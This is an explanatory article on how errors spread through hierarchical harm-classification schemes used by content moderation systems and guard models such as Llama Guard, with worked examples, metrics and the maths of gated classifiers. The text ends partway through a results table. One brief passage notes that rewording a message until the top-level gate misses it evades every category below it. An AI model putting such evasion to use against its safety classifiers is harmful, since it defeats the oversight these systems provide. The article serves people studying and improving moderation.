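# Error propagation in hierarchical harm classification schemes

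## What are flat, hierarchical and multi-label harm schemes?

Content moderation systems sort text and images into kinds of harm, such as hate speech, threats, sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. Social media platforms run them on users' posts, and chatbot developers run them on a language model's inputs and outputs. A model trained to check those inputs and outputs is called a guard model. Every moderation system uses a harm taxonomy, which lists harm categories, their definitions and any nesting among them. Many taxonomies place narrow categories inside broad ones, such as threatening hate within hate. The broad category is the parent, the narrow one is its child, and children of the same parent are siblings.

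Error propagation occurs when a mistake at one level of a hierarchical scheme causes a mistake at another. For example, if a system looks for threatening hate only in messages it has already classified as hate, it will miss any threatening hate that it failed to recognise as hate.

### One message, three designs

Take an invented message about an invented ethnic group: "We will burn out any Ardan family that moves into this street." Most readers would call it both hateful and a threat. Suppose a score of 0.5 or more counts as a yes, and a classifier gives the message 0.9 for threat but only 0.4 for hate, perhaps because it contains no slur.

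A system with independent categories makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each one, such as hate or threats. If a message contains both and the system detects only the threat, the labelling is incomplete, but the message still reaches whoever reviews threats.

A gated system first decides whether a message is hateful, and it considers narrower categories only if the answer is yes. A hate score of 0.4 is too low to pass this gate, so the threat classifier never runs and the system treats the message as harmless.

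A developer can also give a single model the message and the whole category list, and let it return as many labels as apply. It might return "hate", "threat", both or neither. A system that can return several labels is multi-label, whether or not its categories depend on one another. The developer could supply a plain list, or instruct the model to name a child category only together with its parent.

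A scheme is flat if the decision about one category never depends on the decision about another, and hierarchical if its categories are nested. Either kind of scheme can allow one label per item or several.

| | One label per item | Several labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "threat" | "hate" and "threat" |
| Hierarchical | hate → threatening hate | hate → threatening hate, and violence → threats |

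The lower left cell seems to hold two labels. *A Survey of Hierarchical Classification Across Different Application Domains* (Silla and Freitas, 2010) points out that membership of a child class implies membership of its parent, so every hierarchical classifier is trivially multi-label. The survey therefore reserves "multi-label" for classifiers that can assign more than one class at the same level. This distinction matters in moderation. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the taxonomy behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for harm. The taxonomy has a subcategory for threatening hate under hate, and another for threats under violence. The Ardan message fits both, although the OpenAI team tried to make its categories as mutually exclusive as possible. A classifier that can follow only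 one path down the tree must drop one of the two correct labels.

### Where the hierarchy sits

A moderation system can be hierarchical in its definitions, its annotation procedure, its model or decision rule, or its scoring. It can have nesting in one of these without the others, so calling a system hierarchical is not very informative without specifying where the nesting is.

OpenAI's taxonomy builds the hierarchy into its definitions, so a message cannot be threatening hate without being hate. The definitions do not specify how annotators or software should arrive at the labels.

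The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) uses nested labels in its annotation. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, had annotators label 14,100 English tweets at three levels. A tweet is offensive or not, an offensive tweet is targeted or untargeted, and a targeted tweet is aimed at an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. The Ardan message would be offensive, targeted and aimed at a group, and 1,152 of the tweets have this combination of labels. The 9,460 tweets marked as not offensive have no labels at the lower levels. If an annotator wrongly marks an offensive tweet as not offensive, its finer labels are therefore missing from the data before anyone trains a model.

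The same hierarchical labels can be used to train different kinds of model. In *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026) built two systems from the OLID labels. Their cascade uses three separately trained copies of the language model BERT, one for each level, and passes a tweet to the next copy only if the previous one labels it "offensive" or "targeted". Their joint model encodes each tweet once and uses that encoding to compute scores for all three levels. Its lower levels are still trained only on tweets whose true parent label is positive, but no level needs another's output to compute its scores.

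Hierarchical schemes can be scored level by level or end to end. OffensEval, the 2019 competition that used OLID, scored each level as an independent sub-task. Its test set for the targeted-or-untargeted decision holds only the 240 tweets that annotators had marked as offensive, so a system that would have rejected half of them at the top level is not penalized for that when this decision is scored. Ren and colleagues report scores of this kind and add an end-to-end test on 1,321 other tweets. In that test, each level of the cascade works from the previous level's output, and a tweet counts as correct only when all three levels match the annotation. The cascade classified 71.7% of the tweets correctly.

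### The standard arrangements of classifiers

Four arrangements recur in the general literature on hierarchical classification. *HiClass* (Miranda, Köhnecke and Renard, 2022) presents an open-source Python library that implements three of them and compares them with a flat classifier, which chooses among the narrowest categories and ignores their parents. A small tree can show the differences, with hate as the parent of derogatory hate and threatening hate, and violence as the parent of threats and graphic violence.

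**A classifier per node** means one yes-or-no classifier for every category, six in this tree. Developers can train the threatening-hate classifier against all other text, or only against its sibling, derogatory hate. Silla and Freitas cite a text categorisation experiment in which neither policy was clearly more accurate, but the sibling policy needed much less data. However, a classifier trained only on hateful text has no sound basis for scoring harmless text such as a recipe, so it needs an earlier step that filters out text that isn't hateful.

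With **a classifier per parent**, each point where the tree branches has its own classifier, so this tree has three. The first chooses between hate and violence, and each of those categories has its own classifier that chooses between its children.

**A classifier per level** means two here, one for the pair of parents and one for all four children.

**A global or "big-bang" classifier** learns the entire hierarchy in a single model. Miranda and colleagues only planned this for a later release. Silla and Freitas say it avoids the downward spread of errors but requires a more complex algorithm.

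Separately trained classifiers can contradict one another, for instance with a no for hate and a yes for threatening hate. HiClass prevents this by predicting from the top down. If violence scores 0.8 and hate 0.5, the library selects violence and then compares only the child categories of violence, however high threatening hate scores. Under this rule, a child can be selected only if its parent is. Silla and Freitas stress that the rule applies during prediction, not training, so a developer can replace it and keep the same classifiers. The names of the arrangements do not always show which rule is used. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the per-level arrangement as a set of independent decisions and warns of inconsistent results, whereas HiClass applies the top-down rule to it.

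Miranda and colleagues found that all three of their arrangements beat flat classifiers at sorting consumer complaints by product and sub-product. The result transfers poorly to moderation because every complaint concerns some product, whereas most messages on a platform are harmless, and because their measure gave partial credit for the right product with the wrong sub-product.

### Counting errors

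Suppose 10,000 messages include 100 cases of threatening hate. A classifier flags 80 of these cases and misses 20. It also raises 99 false alarms among the other 9,900 messages.

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of messages outside the category that the classifier flags (99 of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (80 of 179, or about 45%). Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.57 here. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over several categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

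All these figures depend on the threshold, the score at which a message counts as positive. Lowering it might raise the hits from 80 to 90 and the false alarms from 99 to 297. Recall would then rise to 90% and precision would fall to 23%.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarises performance over all thresholds in a number from 0 to 1. If five messages are ranked by score and the true threats are first and third, a threshold just below the first message gives a precision of 1 and finds half the threats. Lowering the threshold to just below the third message finds both threats, with a precision of ⅔. A common way to compute the area weights each precision by the recall gained at that point: ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 0.83. Random scores would give an AUPRC close to the category's share of all messages, so 0.3 is poor for a category that covers a quarter of them but impressive for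 one that covers a thousandth.

Two further notions apply only where categories are nested. Hierarchical consistency is the rule that an item assigned to a child also belongs to its parent. If a system labels 100 messages as threatening hate and only 93 of those as hate, it breaks the rule seven times. Hierarchical precision and recall give partial credit for near misses. For each item, let α be the set of predicted categories with all their ancestors, and β the set of true categories with all of theirs. Then, summing over items,

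hierarchical precision = Σ|α ∩ β| / Σ|α|, and hierarchical recall = Σ|α ∩ β| / Σ|β|.

If the system labels the Ardan message derogatory hate when the reference label is threatening hate, it has made a sibling confusion, choosing the wrong child of the right parent. The two label sets share "hate" and differ in their other member, so both measures equal ½ for that message, while an exact-match score would be zero. Hornung and colleagues also describe a loss that penalizes only the earliest wrong decision on the way down the tree, since later ones tend to follow from it.

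Rarity matters for precision because the false alarms come from the messages outside the category. With a category's share of all messages written as π, recall as r and the false-alarm rate as f,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Keep the classifier as it was, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and change only the share. Per million messages the counts are these:

| Share of messages in the category | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
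|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| 0.017% | 136 | 9,998 | 1.3% |

The bottom row uses a real frequency from Markov and colleagues, who found hateful content involving threats in 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled. Child categories are never more common than their parents and are often far rarer, so the problem gets worse further down a taxonomy. Plain accuracy hides this, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 99.983% of those prompts. Markov and colleagues stopped judging their annotators by overall agreement with auditors for the same reason, and instead computed F1 on small samples of likely positives in each category.

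### CHILLGuard: 5 broad and 31 narrow categories

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a guard model for Chinese text, uses a two-level taxonomy based on Chinese regulations and the civil code. Its five broad categories are violations of core socialist values (8 narrow categories), discriminatory content (9), commercial violations (5), infringement of other people's rights (7) and failure to meet the safety demands of specific services (2).

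The Ardan message has at least two plausible places in the scheme. "Promoting ethnic hatred" falls under violations of core socialist values, and "ethnic discrimination content" falls under discriminatory content. These categories are close in meaning but have different parents, so a top-down classifier would have to choose between the parents before it could compare the two categories.

As Yu and colleagues describe it, the labelling skipped the tree's five broad categories. Four language models voted on whether each sample was safe or unsafe, with a fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, to break ties. DeepSeek-V3.2 also assigned the narrow category, in a separate step.

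Their results include an F1 score for each narrow category, with "unsafe" as the positive class. The largest CHILLGuard model scores 87.55 out of 100 on ethnic hatred. The comparison includes rival guard models whose own taxonomies lack these 31 categories, so the score must measure how well a model classifies material about ethnic hatred as safe or unsafe, not how often it names the category. The score for a broad category is a weighted average of the scores for its narrow ones, so the nesting organises the definitions and results but does not test whether a model picks the right broad category.

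Of the 51,745 samples in the test set, 25,054 (48%) are unsafe, which is close to the top row of the table above. At that share, a false-alarm rate of 1% barely lowers precision. On a service where one message in a hundred is unsafe, the same false-alarm rate and a recall of 80% would make more than half of all flags wrong.

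## How do misses and false alarms pass from a parent category to its children?

Gates such as the one that stopped the Ardan message are common in research on hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counted 54 with hierarchical labels, and 43 of them start from a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is hateful. A cascade trained on such labels, like the one Ren and colleagues built, makes the same yes-or-no decision first.

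If the parent classifier wrongly rejects a message (a miss), the message never reaches the child classifiers, but if it wrongly accepts one (a false alarm), a child classifier may still reject it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Progressive Filtering* (Armano, 2016) works out how this affects recall and precision.

### Armano's model

Armano uses the term "progressive filtering" for running one classifier per node from the top down, so that each classifier determines which items reach the categories below it. A whole taxonomy is hard to analyse because developers can settle conflicts between branches in many ways, so Armano analyses a single path from the top of the tree down to one category.

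Take a path with two steps, hate and then threatening hate. In plain notation:

- N is the number of messages, π the share that are hateful, and q the share of hateful messages that are also threatening.
- r₁ and f₁ are the gate's recall and false-alarm rate.
- r₂ and f₂ are the recall and false-alarm rate of the child step, counting only the messages that reach it.

A threatening message ends up with the right label only if both steps accept it, so

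hits = N × π × q × r₁ × r₂.

Path recall is the recall for a child category after applying every gate above it. Here it is r₁ × r₂, and on a longer path it is the product of every step's recall. Because no recall exceeds 1, adding a step lowers path recall unless that step misses nothing. Three steps with a recall of 0.90 each give a path recall of 0.73. To reach 0.90 over three steps, each step would need a recall of about 0.97.

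False alarms for the child category come from two places:

false alarms = N × (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ + N × π × (1 − q) × r₁ × f₂.

The first term counts messages that aren't hateful but that both steps accepted. The second counts hateful messages without a threat, which the gate correctly accepted but the child step should have rejected. An insult aimed at the invented Ardans is a correct hit for hate but a potential false alarm for threatening hate. Armano calls this change of status context switching, and it also works in the other direction. If the gate misses the insult, the rejection is an error for hate but correct for threatening hate.

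A longer path has one source of false alarms per level, because a message can leave its true path at any level. Every remaining classifier must then also wrongly accept the message for it to become a false alarm at the bottom.

### An example with 100,000 messages

Suppose that 170 of 100,000 messages are hateful and 30 of those are threatening. This rate of hateful threats is of the same order of magnitude as the one Markov and colleagues measured in real traffic. The gate and the child step both have a recall of 0.90. The gate has a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and the child step has one of 0.10. The fractions below are averages over many such batches.

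| What the message really is | Messages | Pass the gate | Labelled threatening hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | 30 | 27 | 24.3 |
| Other hate | 140 | 126 | 12.6 |
| Not hateful | 99,830 | 998.3 | 99.8 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,151.3 | 136.7 |

The system catches 24.3 of the 30 threats, a path recall of 0.81. The gate misses 3 and the child step misses another 2.7, so a perfect child step would recover only the 2.7. The system also raises about 112 false alarms, 99.8 from harmless messages and 12.6 from hateful messages without a threat, so its precision is about 18%.

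By comparison, a single detector for threatening hate that runs on every message, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, catches 27 threats and raises about 100 false alarms, for a precision of about 21%. On these figures, the ungated detector is better on both counts.

That result depends heavily on the ungated detector's false-alarm rate of 0.001, which makes it ten times as selective as the gate and a hundred times as selective as the child step. At the gate's rate of 0.01, it would still catch 27 threats but would raise 1,000 false alarms, and precision would drop below 3%. The gated system reaches an overall false-alarm rate of about 0.0011 by running two much less selective classifiers in series, the second on only 1,151 messages. A gate can therefore keep false alarms low with little extra computation, but it adds another chance to miss a threat.

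### When does precision rise along the path?

In the example precision goes up, from 13.3% at the gate (153 of the 1,151 accepted messages are hateful) to 17.8% at the child step. It doesn't have to. Write A for the harmless messages that pass the gate and B for the hateful, non-threatening ones that pass it. Armano's condition for precision not to fall is then

f₂ ≤ q × r₂ × A / (A + B).

Of the gate's 153 hits, only 24.3 (15.9%) are still hits after the child step. To keep precision from falling, false alarms must shrink at least as much, from 998.3 to about 158.5. But the child step can produce false alarms from the gate's 998.3 and also from 126 hateful messages that contain no threat. It can therefore accept at most 158.5 of these 1,124.3 wrong candidates, a false-alarm rate of about 0.141. The assumed rate of 0.10 is below that limit. At 0.20, there would be 225 false alarms and precision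 would fall below 10%.

The limit on false alarms is stricter for rarer child categories. If only 3 of the 170 hateful messages were threatening, the child step would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.014 to keep precision from falling.

In Armano's model, path recall does not depend on the mix of messages, but precision does. The number of positives in a test set is not enough to predict precision because, as Armano points out, the same proportion of positives can come with very different negatives. Suppose a developer tests the example system on 30 threats and 270 other messages. If the 270 are all harmless, such as recipes and football results, the system raises 0.27 false alarms on average and precision is 99%. If they are all hateful messages without a threat, the same system raises 24.3 on average and precision is 50%. Armano recommends averaging over several tests with different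 negatives.

### Blocked messages and wrong turns

Text classification researchers use the term "blocking" for a wrong rejection at a higher level. *Blocking reduction strategies in hierarchical text classification* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2004) proposed the blocking factor, a measure of the extent of blocking, and three ways to reduce it. According to *A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization* (Hatami, Chira and Armano, 2012), blocking can occur wherever a step compares its score with a threshold and stops the search if the score is too low. The Ardan message, with its hate score of 0.4, is an example.

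A gate's recall is thus a ceiling on the recall of everything behind it. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured such a ceiling in a different field, the detection of overlays on web pages. The experiment put a lightweight detector in front of a more accurate model and varied the detector's threshold over 2,364 pages. At a threshold of 0.10, the gate kept every true overlay but forwarded 98.9% of the pages, so it saved almost no computation. At 0.30, it forwarded 62.6% of the pages and kept 79% of the overlays. At 0.50, it forwarded 36.4% and kept 60.2%, and no improvement to the second model could have raised the system's recall above that figure. *WebOverlay* concluded that the accurate model should run on every page except under peak load. This gate ranked pages poorly. A gate that ranked them better would lose fewer overlays for the same saving, but its recall would still limit the system's.

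The best available measurement for offensive language comes from Ren and colleagues, who traced the errors in their end-to-end test back to individual steps. They attribute 19.6% of the errors to the first step, which would be about 73 of some 374 misclassified tweets. That share looks too low, because with only 73 mistakes in 1,321 tweets the first step would have a macro-F1 above 0.9, and they report 0.774 on validation data. If 19.6% is really a share of all the tweets, the first step made about 259 mistakes, or roughly 69% of the errors. That fits the reported score much better. In either case, improving the later steps could not have corrected the first step's mistakes.

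Some top-down systems never reject anything and always choose the most likely branch. They cannot block a message, but they can send it down a branch that doesn't contain the right answer. *HCRE* (2026) followed such errors through a four-level classifier built on a language model. The classifier named the relation between two things mentioned in different documents, so again the data do not concern harm. In the version without the paper's checking procedure, the model chose wrongly at the first level in 65.4% of cases. All of these were still wrong at the second level, where another 2.5% of cases had the right parent but the wrong child. By the fourth level 71.9% of cases were wrong, and 68.7 of those percentage points came from a wrong parent. The first level was unusually inaccurate, so inherited errors make up a larger share of the total than they would with a more accurate first level.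 But there is no sign of recovery at any level, since each level's inherited errors equal all the errors of the level before.

Accuracy may fall from level to level for reasons other than top-down decisions. *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2025) helps isolate the effect of those decisions by comparing top-down classification with a one-step alternative. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sorted 1,800 Amazon product reviews into a tree with 6 broad, 62 middle and 309 narrow categories. In the top-down version, the model first chose a broad category and was then shown only the children of its choice. In the one-step version, it chose from a list of every complete path through the tree. The results below are from prompts without worked examples.

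| | Broad category right | Middle category right | Narrow category right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 84.7% | 57.6% | 43.6% |
| One step | 81.7% | 59.1% | 49.1% |

The top-down figures follow the multiplication rule. The broad category was right 84.7% of the time, and when it was, the middle one was right 68% of the time, which gives 0.847 × 0.68 ≈ 0.576. The one-step figures also follow the rule, to within rounding and a few stray answers, with 0.817 × 0.718 ≈ 0.587. In any consistent scheme, a correct narrow category implies a correct broad one, so the figures must multiply this way with or without gates, and the multiplication alone is not evidence against gates.

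A top-down classifier chooses a branch before it considers the narrower categories, so a close match at the bottom of the tree can't correct a doubtful choice at the top. In this experiment the one-step version started 3 points behind and finished 5.5 points ahead. On a second dataset, of research abstracts in a two-level tree, the two versions finished almost level, at 40.5% for top-down and 40.1% for one step. Choosing a branch early hurt results in the deeper tree and made almost no difference in the shallower one, though two datasets and one model can't establish that depth is the reason. Every review and abstract also belonged somewhere in its tree, unlike most messages on a platform.

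A gate is a single point of failure against deliberate evasion, because anyone who rewords a message until the gate misses it also escapes every category below. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that one moderation service's F1 score fell as low as 0.43 on one of five sets of adversarial prompts.

### Can a later step undo a false alarm?

In Armano's model, every classifier on the path can reject a message, so a child classifier can correct its parent's false alarms. In the example, the child rejects about 898 of the 998 harmless messages that the parent passed. But in many hierarchical classifiers, the lower steps can't reject a message.

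In the cascade built by Ren and colleagues, the second and third classifiers must each pick one of the OLID labels for their level, and neither can label the tweet as not offensive. A harmless tweet that the first classifier wrongly flags therefore always gets at least one finer label, and perhaps a target that doesn't exist.

The same restriction would change the worked example. Suppose the child step had to choose between threatening and derogatory hate, and chose "threatening" for a tenth of the harmless messages, as before. The gate's other 898 mistakes would become false alarms for derogatory hate, while the number of false alarms for threatening hate would stay the same as in the table.

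Hatami and colleagues use the term "mandatory leaf-node prediction" for the rule that every item must end in one of the narrowest categories. If a developer drops this rule and lets the child step answer "none", that step can reject false alarms from the parent, which improves the child category's precision. But it can also reject true cases, which adds another point where the system can miss a threat.

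The child step must also have learned when to reject an item, which it cannot do reliably if its only negative examples came from sibling categories. Armano recommends training each step to be robust to the false alarms it will receive from its parent.

Even a correct "none" only keeps a harmless message out of the threatening-hate category. The message is still labeled "hate" unless the system removes a parent label when it assigns no child label. Doing this automatically would be risky because Armano's model allows a parent category to have members that belong to none of its children, and a hateful message of that kind would lose its correct label.

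### What the multiplication takes for granted

The formulas need error rates for particular groups of messages, but developers often have rates for different groups. Armano's model therefore uses approximations, which hold if each classifier agrees closely with the truth. Three of these approximations matter for moderation.

One assumption is that the gate's recall is the same for every kind of hate. The gate in the example finds 153 of 170 hateful messages, but the 17 it misses may not be a representative sample. If they were all threats, only 13 threats would pass the gate and the system would catch 11.7 of 30, for a path recall of 0.39. If none of them were threats, it would catch 27, for a path recall of 0.90. Both cases are consistent with a gate recall of 0.90 for hate. Threats without slurs could well be harder for a hate classifier to detect than crude insults, and explicit threats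 could be easier. The developer can resolve this uncertainty only by measuring the gate's recall on threatening hate itself. Multiplying that figure by the child step's measured recall on the threats that passed gives the exact path recall.

Another approximation is that the child step wrongly accepts harmless messages and hateful messages without a threat at the same rate. In the example, most of the messages it should reject are harmless, so the rate for harmless messages matters far more. Suppose these are mostly news reports about threats, or victims quoting what someone wrote to them, and the child step accepts 30% of them instead of 10%. False alarms then rise from 112 to 312, and precision falls to about 7%. If the child step instead accepts 30% of the hateful messages without a threat, false alarms rise only to 138, and precision falls to 15%.

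The remaining problem is that recall on the messages that pass the gate may differ from recall on all messages. Suppose a developer tests the two steps separately on all 30 threats, and each misses 3. If they miss the same 3, the other 27 get through both steps. If they miss different ones, only 24 do. In general, with s₂ for the child step's recall on all threats,

r₁ + s₂ − 1 ≤ path recall ≤ the smaller of r₁ and s₂,

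with zero as the floor if the left side is negative. For two recalls of 0.90, path recall therefore lies between 0.80 and 0.90. The familiar 0.81 is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one step makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely.

Medical statisticians have studied this for decades, because doctors often order a second test only if the first is positive. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the formula for recall when both tests must be positive. In the notation used here it is

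path recall = r₁ × s₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of the two results among true cases. It is positive if the tests tend to succeed and fail together. With two recalls of 0.90, c can range from −0.01 to 0.09.

Positive dependence also makes the second step look better than it is. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the second test then has a higher recall among people who tested positive on the first and a lower one among those who tested negative. If both steps in the moderation example miss the same 3 threats, the child step's recall is 27 out of 27 on the messages it receives and zero on those the gate rejected. Someone who looked only at the messages that passed would conclude that the child step never misses a threat, although it would miss one in ten without the gate. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis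 of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, warn that estimates from studies with conditional testing are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for that conditioning.

### Shared errors matter more for false alarms

A gated system misses fewer threats overall when the gate and the child classifier tend to miss the same ones, because a threat the gate has already missed cannot be missed again. Overlap in their false alarms has the opposite effect, raising the total number of false alarms, and this harm can be much larger than the benefit from overlapping misses.

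The gate accepts 1% of the 99,830 harmless messages, which produces 998 false alarms. If the child step would accept 10% of all the harmless messages, and the two steps make mistakes independently, about 100 messages pass both. Depending on how much the mistakes overlap, the number of false alarms that pass both steps could be anywhere from 0 to 998, compared with a range of 24 to 27 for threats caught. A correlation of only 0.1 between the two steps' mistakes on harmless messages would raise the expected number of false alarms from 100 to about 400.

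Fanshawe and colleagues report counts for patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Every patient in their table had both results, so the counts show what would happen if a diagnosis required two positives. Of 10 patients with cancer, the first test found 9. The second found 8 of those 9 and missed the same patient as the first. Requiring two positives would therefore find 8 patients, compared with an expected 7.2 if the results were independent. The correlation between the two results in these patients was 0.667, a rough estimate because there were only ten cases. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the results were independent, 11 people would be expected to have two false positives, but 63 did.

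Repeating the same test is an extreme case. Two steps of a moderation system check for different things, so their mistakes may overlap less. But they often use similar models on the same text, and a quoted slur or a violent song lyric could trigger a false alarm at both. A developer who multiplies their separately measured false-alarm rates would then underestimate how often both steps raise a false alarm, perhaps by a large factor.

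*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, including those from different developers. This measure does not transfer directly to yes-or-no gates, because two models that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. The relevant measure for a gate is how often both models are wrong on the same message.

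*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a count for two models that judge other models' answers. On one benchmark, the judge called JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24, with 15 on the same items. The paper also states that always picking the right judge would give 95.7% accuracy, which implies about 350 items. Independent errors would then have coincided on about 5 items, a third of the observed overlap. The overlap combines both directions of error in a task unrelated to moderation, so it cannot supply a correlation for the worked example, but it makes independence a poor default assumption when two language models work in series.

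## Does Llama Guard's safe-or-unsafe verdict act as a gate?

In its usual mode, Llama Guard, a family of open guard models from Meta, uses its verdict as a gate. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and names harm categories only after "unsafe". A wrong "safe" therefore loses every category, as does a miss by the first classifier in a cascade. But the verdict is not quite the same as that classifier, and Llama Guard has another mode with no shared verdict.

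### The answer, token by token

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe the first version, which they made by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 language model, with 7 billion parameters. The input tells the model whether to assess the user's messages or the chatbot's replies. It also contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation and the required output format. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

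1. The first token is either "safe" or "unsafe".
2. If it is "safe", the answer ends there.
3. If it is "unsafe", the model starts a new line and writes the code of each violated category, such as O3 for the third on the list, with commas between the codes.

A category can appear only in an answer that began with "unsafe", so

P(category listed) = P(unsafe) × P(category listed | unsafe),

where the last term is the probability that the category appears once the first token is "unsafe".

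Suppose the model gives the message about Ardan families a 0.45 probability of "unsafe" and, after that token, a 0.95 probability of listing the category for violence and hate. The probability of both is about 0.43. If the software always takes the likelier first token, the answer is "safe". Suppose a question about buying an illegal gun also gets a 0.45 probability of "unsafe", with the weapons category almost certain to follow. The answer is again "safe", so the outputs don't show that the first message nearly triggered the category for violence and the second the category for weapons.

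The software can also record the probability of the first token, which Inan and colleagues use as the model's score. A developer who flags everything above 0.4 would catch both messages. But this score covers all the categories, so lowering the threshold to catch more threats also lowers it for drugs, sexual content and self-harm, and causes more false alarms in each.

Because Meta published the model's weights, a developer could also force the answer to start with "unsafe" and read the category that follows. This might recover the lost category for a harmful message, but the result would mean little for a harmless one, because harmless messages have no category in the training data.

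In a cascade, the first classifier usually has no information about the narrower categories. Llama Guard's input includes the whole category list, so evidence for a specific category can influence the verdict, which is the first token, even though the format limits what the answer can contain.

"Unsafe" also means only that the conversation violates at least one listed category, whereas a message can be hateful without fitting any subcategory of hate. The format doesn't allow "unsafe" followed by "none of these", so a harmless message wrongly judged unsafe also gets at least one wrong category, as in the cascade that Ren and colleagues built.

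### What an early category does to later ones

When a message violates several categories, the model generates each code with the previous codes in its context. This resembles a classifier chain, a method in which classifiers make yes-or-no decisions about labels in a fixed order, and each receives the text plus all the earlier decisions. *Scalable Multi-Output Label Prediction* (2015) gives the underlying identity. For a text x and labels y₁ to y_L,

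P(y₁, …, y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

The identity is exact, and it lets a chain use the way some labels tend to occur together. Errors spread because greedy inference settles each label before moving to the next and never revises it. A wrong early label then becomes part of the evidence for all the later ones.

Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, trace the problem to a mismatch between training and use. Each classifier is trained with the true values of the earlier labels, but in use it receives the chain's predictions of them. If each prediction is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that the classifier in position j receives only correct labels is (1 − ε)^(j−1). With ε = 0.1, that is 66% for the fifth label and 25% for the fourteenth. Senge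 and colleagues think the real decline is likely to be steeper, because a classifier with wrong inputs is more likely to make a mistake.

They tested this on three standard datasets, using 500 random label orders and comparing the chain's error at each position with that of independent classifiers. On two datasets the chain did worse from the start, and its disadvantage grew with position. On the third it did better at the first positions and worse at later ones.

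They then used artificial data to vary the number of labels from 5 to 25. With weakly related labels, the chain already did worse at five. With strongly related labels, it did better for small and moderate numbers, but not beyond 15. Related labels make a chain useful, but they also make it vulnerable, because earlier labels can only mislead a classifier that uses them. *Label Cluster Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to run several chains with different label orders and combine their results.

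Fine-tuning a language model on correct answers creates the same mismatch. In Llama Guard's training data, a second category always follows a correct first one, but when the model classifies new messages, its first category may be wrong. If it has labelled the Ardan message only as a property crime because of the burning, it must generate the rest of the list from a context unlike any in its training data.

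Unlike a chain, which makes a decision about every label, Llama Guard lists only the positive ones and can stop at any point. If it stops too early, it misses any remaining categories that apply. A wrong category also does less damage than a wrong "safe" verdict, which ends the output, because the model still has the message in its context and can list the right category next.

The first Llama Guard was probably trained on few examples that listed more than one category. Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 prompts and the same number of responses. In each set, the counts for the six categories and "safe" add up to 13,997, so each item apparently had a single label. The format allowed several categories, but training on such data would teach a model to list only one.

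### One category per prompt

A developer can also put a single category in the prompt, have the model generate only the first token, and repeat this for every category. Inan and colleagues call this 1-vs-all classification. The six categories from 2023 require six runs, each with its own verdict and, optionally, its own threshold. This removes the shared gate, so a "safe" for drugs has no effect on the verdict for violence. It also prevents one listed code from influencing the next.

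This mode works only if "unsafe" means "violates something on this list" and not "harmful" in general. Inan and colleagues trained the model for this by altering the training examples. In some, they deleted a random number of categories that the item did not violate and kept its label. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise which number went with which harm.

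The relabelling lets developers choose their own categories, but it changes what "safe" means. If the developer of a shop's chatbot removes the category for violence and hate, the correct answer to the Ardan message becomes "safe". The log entry looks the same as the one for a recipe, so anyone who counts harmless messages by their "safe" verdicts will include the threat.

The 2023 taxonomy also has a dependency that neither mode removes. Criminal Planning is a residual category for encouragement of, or help with, miscellaneous crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft. An item belongs there only if it could not be read as violating any of the other five categories. The Ardan message threatens arson, but it also encourages violence, so it belongs under Violence & Hate. If the model detects the arson but not the violence, it will answer "unsafe" with the wrong category, which is a sibling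 confusion instead of a miss.

The residual rule fits awkwardly with the relabelled training examples. In an example like the Ardan message, the only label is Violence & Hate. When Inan and colleagues delete that category from the prompt, the correct answer becomes "safe", even though Criminal Planning, which mentions arson, may still be on the list. A person who saw only the shortened list would probably call the message a violation.

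To match its training data, Llama Guard must exclude from Criminal Planning any content that belongs to categories removed from the prompt, even when Criminal Planning is the only category left. Running one category at a time therefore doesn't make this taxonomy flat, although it does remove the gate.

### The 2023 results

Inan and colleagues held back a quarter of their data for testing and scored the model by AUPRC. The table shows the number of labelled prompts before that split.

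| Category | Labelled prompts | AUPRC for prompts | AUPRC for responses |
|---|---|---|---|
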